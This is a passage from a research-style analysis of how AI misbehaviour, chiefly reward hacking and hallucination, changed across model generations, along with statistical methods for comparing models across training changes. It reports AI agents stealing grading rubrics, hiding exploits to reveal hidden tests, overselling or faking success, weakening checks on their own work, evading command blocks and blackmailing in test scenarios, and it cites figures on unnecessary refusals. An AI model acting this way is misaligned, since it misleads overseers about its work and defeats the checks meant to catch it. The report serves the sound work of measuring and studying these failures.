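METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode. The model tried various elaborate ways of stealing the grading rubric from the testing software. Rogero (2026) includes this finding in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a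 nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI.

The 80% figure includes failed attempts, and the early version of the benchmark may have had weaknesses that its makers later fixed. There is also no comparable figure for an older model, so this result can't show that Opus 4.6 was worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it shows that reward hacking had not disappeared from Anthropic's models, even though the previous model, Opus 4.5, had a rate of zero on Thaman's benchmark.

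In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt similarly wrote that the same two models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. For example, when he had models build complete programs for breaking into software, they sometimes simulated part of the attack and presented the result as a full success. Telling the models explicitly what counted as cheating prevented the worst cases but not the milder exaggeration.

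Greenblatt thought Opus 4.6 cheated more than Opus 4.5, but he had also moved to harder tasks without automatic scoring around the time it came out, and he considers that a likely reason. He says his use is unusual because he often runs the models unsupervised for long periods on work near the limit of their abilities. People who work closely with a model on ordinary programming would probably see less of this. He had not seen Anthropic's models tell clear, deliberate lies. He describes a tendency to make work look successful, and doubts that the models do it consciously. He attributes it mostly to the rewards graders give for hard-to-check tasks.

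His forecast in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* was also closer to the temporary-disturbance view than the title suggests. He gave about a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, and about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear. He expected it to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about whether the work is good.

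Evidence from ordinary users supports the same conclusion. Rogero reports that the research organization Transluce examined transcripts of people's programming sessions with AI agents and often found agents lying about whether a task had succeeded or weakening the checks on their own work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

OpenAI's models also show no clear return to earlier behavior. Before o3's release, METR found attempted hacks in 1% to 2% of the model's runs on two test suites combined. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's later figure for GPT-5 on the same suites, 18 hacks in 789 runs (2.3%). The two figures may reflect different mixes of tasks and better monitoring, but they show no decline. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks. Rogero reports that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with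 the same testing software. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR did not consider Sol's scores a reliable measure of its ability.

METR's ranking of Sol is more useful for detecting a trend than the 80% figure for Opus 4.6, because METR compared models on the same kind of test. Sol, a 2026 reasoning model, exceeded the earlier ones. If a disturbance had begun with o1-preview or o3 and then faded, Sol would not have exceeded them unless it had started a new disturbance.

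Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, published another high figure in June 2026. It had a language model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems, and the reviewer judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful runs. The share of all runs was lower unless every run succeeded. Programmers normally look up published fixes, and doing so counts as cheating here only because the benchmark is meant to measure problem-solving. A model's opportunity to look up a fix also depends on the setup, since it may find one on the web or in later changes stored with the project's code. Gabor and colleagues note that models have used the stored changes on SWE-bench, a related benchmark. Any difference between this 63% and rates from 2024 could therefore partly reflect a change in opportunity.

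### Benchmarks that disagree on direction

Tests that run many models on the same tasks avoid some of these problems, but their results conflict on whether better models hack more. The table combines Gabor and colleagues' results with Rogero's summary of the other tests.

| Test | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | mostly solvable contest problems, with test files the model can edit | no significant trend over time, but a fall among Anthropic's reasoning models |
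| ImpossibleBench | tests altered so that no honest solution passes | more capable models hack more, except Claude models |
| SpecBench | long programming tasks | more capable models hack less |
| Cursor's audit | real software problems with published fixes | more capable models hack more, except GPT models |

These tests measure different things. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the unit tests for programming problems so that they were wrong or contradicted each other. Any program that passes must therefore be a hack, and a more skilled model may hack more often just because it is better at making programs pass. Thaman regards ImpossibleBench as a measure of the ability to cheat, and his own benchmark, where honest solutions exist, as a measure of the inclination to cheat.

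EvilGenie contains 154 hard problems from programming contests. The agent can read or change any file in its working folder, which holds the problem, most of the test cases and the script that runs them. Gabor and colleagues kept the remaining test cases hidden. They compared ten models in a common setup, including the non-reasoning models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a clear outlier for hacking on the problems with sound tests. Anthropic's later reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, which matches the pattern in Thaman's benchmark.

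Nine of the EvilGenie problems have faulty tests that reject some correct answers. On these, OpenAI's programming agent, running GPT-5, hacked four times (44%), and Anthropic's, running Claude Sonnet 4, hacked three times (33%). On the ImpossibleBench versions of similar problems, the rates were about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model may be more willing to hard-code the answer that a faulty test requires if that answer is correct. With only nine problems, GPT-5's true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%, so it is unclear which model hacks more on EvilGenie. But the gap from ImpossibleBench is large enough to show that a small change in the kind of faulty test can matter more than the choice of model.

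The measured rate of hacking also depends on how a hack is defined. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote programs that passed many of the test cases but did not solve the general problem, for example by returning a fixed answer for every large input. Gabor and colleagues call these heuristic solutions and count them as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking. GPT-5 judged 4.5% of Sonnet 4's runs to be strict reward hacking, and 25.3% when heuristic solutions were included. A developer who trained a model to replace hard-coded answers with heuristics would lower the strict rate without making its code much more useful.

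### Less hacking, or harder tasks

Gabor and colleagues also point out that models hack less on tasks they can solve, so the hacking rate on a fixed set of tasks may fall because the model has become more capable. They can't rule out that hacking has only moved to harder tasks.

Suppose three successive models each hack on 20% of the tasks they can't solve and never on the others. On a fixed benchmark where they solve 50%, 75% and 95% of the tasks, their hacking rates are 10%, 5% and 1%. If evaluators instead made the tasks harder for each new model, so that every model solved half of them, the rate would stay at 10%. The fixed benchmark therefore shows a tenfold improvement even though all three models are equally likely to hack on a task they can't solve.

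In Thaman's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 16% of the tasks and hacked in 3.9% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed 11.5% and hacked in none of its 275 runs. If Opus 4.5 had hacked as often relative to its failures as 3.7 Sonnet did, its rate would have been about 2.8%, or roughly eight runs. By this rough estimate, greater skill explains only a small part of the fall, and Opus 4.5 was less prone to hack on tasks of that difficulty.

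That check does not extend to much harder tasks. The MirrorCode result for Opus 4.6 and Greenblatt's experience suggest that the inclination to hack returns when a model works for a long time on a task near the limit of its ability. Both explanations can therefore be partly right: Anthropic reduced hacking on ordinary programming tasks, while the remaining hacking became concentrated on work that older models could not do and most benchmarks did not include.

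Blocking a particular hack can also lead models to try others that a count of hard-coded test answers would miss. When Alibaba's Qwen team stopped its agents from using certain GitHub commands to find answers, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In another case that Rogero describes, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking, then tried to find the answer key online and decode it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

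Audit scores and reward hacking can also change independently. Anthropic found in a 2025 experiment that learning to reward hack made a model much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this wider misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. An audit made up mostly of conversations could therefore show improvement even if the model still misbehaves when it works as an agent.

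The same research tested another remedy, inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model then learned to hack as a way of following instructions, and the wider misbehavior mostly did not develop. A developer who relies on this method could produce a model that scores very well on honesty but still hacks when it is stuck. Rogero adds that researchers have found gaps in the method and that Anthropic recommends it only as one defense among several.

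### What METR could conclude from Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in Claude Mythos 5 and a second model. This is a forecast from a trend, and it assumes no break between the earlier models and the later ones. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

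In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined these arguments for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

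The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during that process.

A falling misbehavior score is therefore limited evidence about risk. If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do much harm, it may rise as they become more capable, even if audit scores stay the same. The scores are still useful for comparing models on the behaviors the audits test for, but they are weaker evidence about behavior that appears only on long tasks or only when a model detects no sign of testing.

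### Which behaviors returned to earlier levels

Whether a disturbance was temporary depends on the behavior and the company:

| Behavior | Models without reasoning RL | Early reasoning models | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking on Thaman's tasks, Anthropic | 0.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Blackmail in Anthropic's tests | not compared here | common | essentially 0% |
| Hacking on METR's two suites, OpenAI | no rate | 1% to 2% | 2.3% |
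| Hacking on MirrorCode, Anthropic | no rate | no rate | about 80% |

The clearest case of a behavior returning to its earlier level is hacking by Anthropic's models on ordinary programming tasks. The rate of blackmail in test scenarios is also no higher than before, since it is essentially zero, but this applies only to situations like those in the tests. Hallucination followed a similar course after o3 in some of OpenAI's tests. In all three cases, developers had a well-defined behavior that they could measure and train against.

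Reward hacking by OpenAI's models had not clearly fallen by mid-2026, and METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests it rose. There is no rate for GPT-4o on the same tasks, so the size of any increase from GPT-4o to Sol is unknown. Sol has probably not returned to GPT-4o's level, because GPT-4o hacked far less than o3 on Thaman's benchmark and Sol cheated more than any public model in METR's comparison.

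Several behaviors were never measured in older models, so it is unknown whether they have returned to earlier levels. Chat models did not work unsupervised for days, so there is no record of whether they would oversell such work. They also lacked the skill to carry out attacks like those by Mythos 5. Automated audits could in principle cover older models, since they need only a conversation, but Leike's comparison starts with the Claude 4 models. Leaving these behaviors out when comparing older and newer models would make the recovery look more complete than it was.

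## Ways to compare models from before and after the change

Researchers can still fill some gaps in the record by running the missing tests on older models, but this is becoming harder because developers retire those models. Researchers can instead link different tests, vary how much one model reasons, or plot behavior against something other than the date. These methods need less access to old models but rest on stronger assumptions.

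### Running one test on old and new models

Retesting means giving the same test, unchanged, to models from both periods. Differences in questions, graders or denominators then can't create a break, which is why Thaman's benchmark was so useful for comparing reward hacking. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a later list from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* show how long researchers can do this through the companies' own services:

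| Model | Reasoning model | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | no | July 14, 2025 |
| o1-preview | yes | July 28, 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | October 28, 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | February 19, 2026 |
| o1 | yes | October 23, 2026 |
| o3 | yes | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o (last versions) | no | January 14, 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | January 22, 2027 |

On December 5, 2026, GPT-4o and o3 were the only full-sized models from OpenAI's PersonQA series that were still available, and o3 would remain available for less than a week. Outside researchers could still test both models with SimpleQA or a new test of long answers.

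Some models can still be used after these dates. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a retired model, and Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of the Claude models they host. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, which had no reasoning RL, in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users as an exception, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights (the model's internal numbers) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It doesn't promise outsiders access, though it hopes to make past models available again.

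Models with open weights don't have this problem, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the same model. DeepSeek published the weights of V3, R1-Zero and R1, so researchers can keep running new tests on its models from before and after the change in training. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, researchers will increasingly depend on measurements made while the models were available.

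Even with access, running the same questions may not give a fair comparison. METR changed the software it uses to run models and repeated its old tasks with five models. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), o3's time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 56 to 59, which halved the gap between them. The margins of error are wide, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the tasks in the old software. A setup that suits one model can therefore create a difference unrelated to training.

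Sometimes the old setup can't be reproduced. Many older tests fix a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onward accept only the default value, so a test that sets the temperature to zero has to change before it can run on them.

Newer models may also have seen a public test's answers in training, which would make them look more accurate than they are. Writing new questions avoids this, but the questions should cover facts from before the oldest model's training cutoff, so that older models don't lose points for not knowing about later events.

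Researchers can regrade the saved answers of a model that is no longer available. Regrading corrects for a change of grader or denominator, but not for a change of questions. Researchers should apply the new method to every model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A chart that combined old figures for some models with corrected figures for others would show a false bend.

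### Splicing two versions of a test

Government statisticians have the same problem when they change a survey or a definition. The OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007) distinguishes breaks caused by a change in measurement from breaks caused by real events, such as a war or a new tax. Switching from one hallucination test to another is a change in measurement, while the introduction of reasoning RL would be a real event. If both happen at once, the series alone can't show how much each contributed.

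The usual solution is to produce figures using both the old and new methods for a while. The Scottish Government's *Guide to basic quality assurance in statistics* requires at least one year's figure using both methods, so that users can see a like-for-like change. Statisticians can then use the ratio between the two versions to convert the older figures, which is called splicing. The OECD warns that this ratio strictly applies only to the period when both versions existed, and that it is hard to know how far back it stays accurate.

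With AI models, the overlap consists of models that have taken both tests. Suppose an old chat model made errors on 30% of an old test and a new reasoning model makes errors on 12% of a new one. Model X took both, with error rates of 20% on the old test and 10% on the new one. Its error rate on the new test is half its rate on the old one, so the chat model's 30% becomes 15% on the new test, and errors seem to have fallen from 15% to 12%.

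A second overlapping model, Y, has an error rate of 24% on the old test and 6% on the new one. Its ratio of 0.25 converts the chat model's 30% to 7.5%, so errors seem to have risen from 7.5% to 12%. An analyst with only model X would have had no sign of a problem. Averaging the two ratios doesn't solve it, because the right ratio is the one the old chat model would have had. If Y is a chat model and X is a reasoning model, Y is probably the better guide.

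METR's update provides a real example. METR expanded its tasks from 170 to 228, changed its software, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available. Time horizons here are in minutes:

| Model | Reasoning model | Old version | New version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | no | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | no | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
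| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | yes | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | yes | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

The ratio is below 1 for both chat models and above 1 for every reasoning model. Random variation explains some of this, and the new tasks probably have a different mix of difficulty, so reasoning may not be the cause. Still, applying a reasoning model's ratio to a chat model would badly overestimate its time horizon. GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes on the old version. Multiplying that by o3's ratio gives about 12 minutes on the new version, and using the ratio for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 gives about 4. METR measured about 5, with an interval of 3 to 10.

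The change also shortened the horizon's estimated doubling time for models since 2023, from 165 to 131 days. To extend the new series back to GPT-2, METR used the old figures for the earliest models without converting them, which assumes that the change would not have altered them. The overall doubling time stayed at 196 days, but it would have been shorter if those models' horizons had shrunk as much as GPT-4's.

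Economists disagree about how to spread such a correction over the older data. An analyst can assume that the old series had the wrong level throughout, or that its growth rate was wrong and the error built up gradually. *A mixed splicing procedure for economic time series* treats these assumptions as extremes and divides the correction between them according to what the analyst knows about the cause. For METR's models, converting every old figure by the same ratio would be wrong because the ratio changed over the series.

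More overlap makes a splice more reliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked 38 benchmarks through 179 models, using the S-shaped formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. That was enough overlap to show where the links failed. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so one capability number doesn't describe them fully.

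A similar index of behavior would have to assume that every test measures the same underlying tendency, which looks doubtful for hallucination. In OpenAI's August 2025 figures, GPT-4o had error rates of 52% on SimpleQA and 5.6% in biographies, so its biography rate was 0.11 times its SimpleQA rate. For o3, the rates were 46% and 24.2%, a ratio of 0.53. Splicing the two tests together with one model's ratio would misestimate the other model's error rate by a factor of about five.

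### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models let the user turn extended reasoning on or off. Comparing the two settings isolates the effect of reasoning at run time, but not the effect of the RL training.

Changing models and switching on reasoning can have opposite effects, as results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show. Anthropic tested how often the model refused requests that it could have answered safely. With extended reasoning off, it made 45% fewer of these refusals than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with reasoning on, it made 31% fewer. Switching reasoning on therefore increased unnecessary refusals by about a quarter, from 55 to 69 for every 100 made by the older model.

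Neither number measures the effect of reasoning RL. Results from the switch leave out the effect of training, and the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is affected by everything else that changed between the models. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer the more helpful of two acceptable replies, which probably explains much of the fall.

Comparing the same model with reasoning switched on and off can also completely miss a large effect of reasoning RL. Suppose a model makes errors on 25% of questions before the RL and on 40% after it, whether or not it reasons at length. The comparison would show no difference, even though training raised the error rate by 15 percentage points. To detect the increase, researchers also need to test the model from before the RL, ideally both with and without a prompt to write out its reasoning.

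OpenAI describes the thinking and fast versions of GPT-5 as separate models, so comparing them mixes the effects of training with those of run-time reasoning.

### Replacing the date

Plotting behavior against capability instead of release date can remove a jump, as well as a slope change like the one in the earlier false-answers example. Suppose five successive models have capability scores of 130, 132, 134, 144 and 146, and reward hacking rates of 2, 3, 4, 9 and 10%. The hacking rate jumps by 5 percentage points at the fourth model when plotted by release, but all five models lie on a straight line when plotted against capability, with the rate rising one percentage point for every two points of capability.

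Both charts are correct. The chart by release shows what users would have noticed, while the chart by capability shows whether the fourth model hacked more than expected for its capability. If reasoning RL raised hacking by making the model more capable, the second chart leaves out that effect, because it compares the model only with equally capable models. An analyst who wants the total effect of the training shouldn't hold capability constant.

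Matching models on skill didn't remove the difference in hacking between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and R1-Zero on Thaman's benchmark. This comparison includes only one chat model, so the evidence is limited.

Hallucination is harder to compare by matching models on capability, because models with similar capability scores can differ widely in factual knowledge. Ho and colleagues put o1-mini at 2.16 on their scale when it reasoned at length, slightly above GPT-4.5 at 2.09. But o1-mini answered only 7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-4.5. It would be better to match models on their accuracy on a separate set of factual questions.

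Capability scores also depend on how much a model is allowed to reason. Ho and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an allowance of 64,000 reasoning tokens and Claude Opus 4 with 16,000, and the same weights would score differently at other settings. An analyst should therefore measure behavior and capability in the same mode, or the model will be misplaced on the chart.

Comparing models by their amount of RL is closer to the suspected cause than comparing them by capability, but developers rarely publish that amount. The system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 both mention reinforcement learning without saying how much was used. OpenAI did reveal that o3 had about ten times as much as o1, which allows a rough comparison. On PersonQA, false answers fell from GPT-4o to o1 and rose again with o3, so ordering these models by amount of RL alone doesn't produce a steady trend.

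Reward hacking rates on Thaman's benchmark rise from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3, but whether they show a break depends on a made-up value for GPT-4o's RL. Developers scale RL in multiples, so a logarithmic axis is natural, but zero has no logarithm and GPT-4o has to be assigned some positive amount. The line through o1 and o3 rises by 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in RL, and GPT-4o falls on that line only if it is assigned about a fifteenth of o1's RL. If it is assigned less, the curve bends.

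### Fixing the dates in advance

Ignoring a break can make a series look as if it has a unit root, and so no stable trend, as *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed for economic data. In a series with a unit root, each value equals the last one plus a random change, and possibly a constant drift, so the effect of a shock never fades. A series that fluctuates around a trend line returns to it after a shock. Forecasts of AI model behavior should start from the latest model's value if the series has a unit root. If the series returns to a trend line instead, one unusually bad model is little reason to expect its successors to be bad.

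Perron proved that the standard tests can't tell the two apart, even with unlimited data, if the trend has a single break that the analyst leaves out. The eight invented releases in the first section, whose error rate jumps at release 5, help show why. Their error rates differ from a single line through all eight by about +3, 0, −4, −7, +6, +3, +1 and −2 points. Except at the jump, each difference is fairly close to the one before it, as if shocks lingered from release to release. Separate lines for releases 1–4 and 5–8 fit the error rates exactly.

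Perron tested 14 long economic series for a unit root, which would mean that they wander without returning to a fixed trend. When he allowed for a sudden drop in level in 1929, he could reject a unit root for 11 of them. He could also reject one for American output after the Second World War when he allowed for a change in slope at the 1973 oil shock. Measurements of AI behavior that seem to wander may likewise follow two fairly orderly trends, one before the change and one after, so apparent wandering isn't enough reason to avoid fitting trends. However, series of eight or ten models are far too short for Perron's tests.

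Perron's conclusion depends on treating 1929 and 1973 as outside events whose dates were not taken from the data. Zivot and Andrews disputed that assumption in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*. An economist picks 1929 partly because the series fell so far, and September 2024 is open to the same objection. Searching the data for a date, however, can produce false detections. When Ho and colleagues simulated capability scores with no acceleration and let their method choose the date, it still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

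For AI models, it is safest to choose the break date from the training history before looking at the scores, for example by using the date of each company's first reasoning model. Modeling a level shift requires only that date. Modeling a temporary disturbance also requires an end date, and choosing one because scores had improved guarantees that the trend will seem to recover. The analyst could instead use the date of the first model trained with a documented countermeasure, if the developer identifies it.

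Fitting a temporary disturbance that covers only one model gives the same trend line as deleting that model, because the extra term accounts for the model's entire deviation from the trend. On the bias test BBQ, o1-preview did far worse than both GPT-4o and o1, so fitting a temporary disturbance there means deciding to ignore o1-preview. That may be reasonable for a preview release, but the fit provides no evidence that it is.

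If reasoning RL was one of many changes in training rather than an exceptional event like the 1929 crash, the next change could shift the trend again, so forecasts need a wider margin of error than the scatter around the current trend line would give.

### Choosing a fit for a purpose

Someone who only wants to describe the record can fit trend lines without knowing what caused a break. The OECD recommends marking every measurement break, estimating its size where possible, and not connecting points across it on a graph. It also accepts that a clean break can be better than continuing an outdated measure, and this applies to tests that nearly all new models pass. For hallucination, this would mean plotting SimpleQA and PersonQA as separate lines and clearly marking any change in the model version behind a model name.

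Estimating the effect of reasoning RL may not require a trend. A matched comparison or a series of checkpoints shows the effect directly, and dozens of unmatched releases wouldn't replace either one. Forecasting does require a trend, but the analyst doesn't need to know its cause as long as the relation holds for the next model. Epoch AI's method of scoring each curve on later data is a good way to choose between fits, but most behavioral series are still too short for it, so the analyst has to justify the choice from what is known about training.

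| Purpose | Fit that the purpose permits | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the record | A separate line for each version of a test; a level shift or slope change at a date fixed in advance | One test run on several models from each period, with model versions, abstentions and denominators stated |
| Estimating the effect of reasoning RL | The difference between matched models, or a curve across checkpoints plotted against the amount of RL; no line through releases | Models that share a base and differ only in RL, or checkpoints that include one from before RL, tested in the same reasoning mode |
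| Forecasting the next model | A line through models since the last large change in training; the old trend only if later models have returned to it | Several recent models on one test, older models on the same test if the forecast uses the old trend, and some knowledge of how the next model's training will differ |
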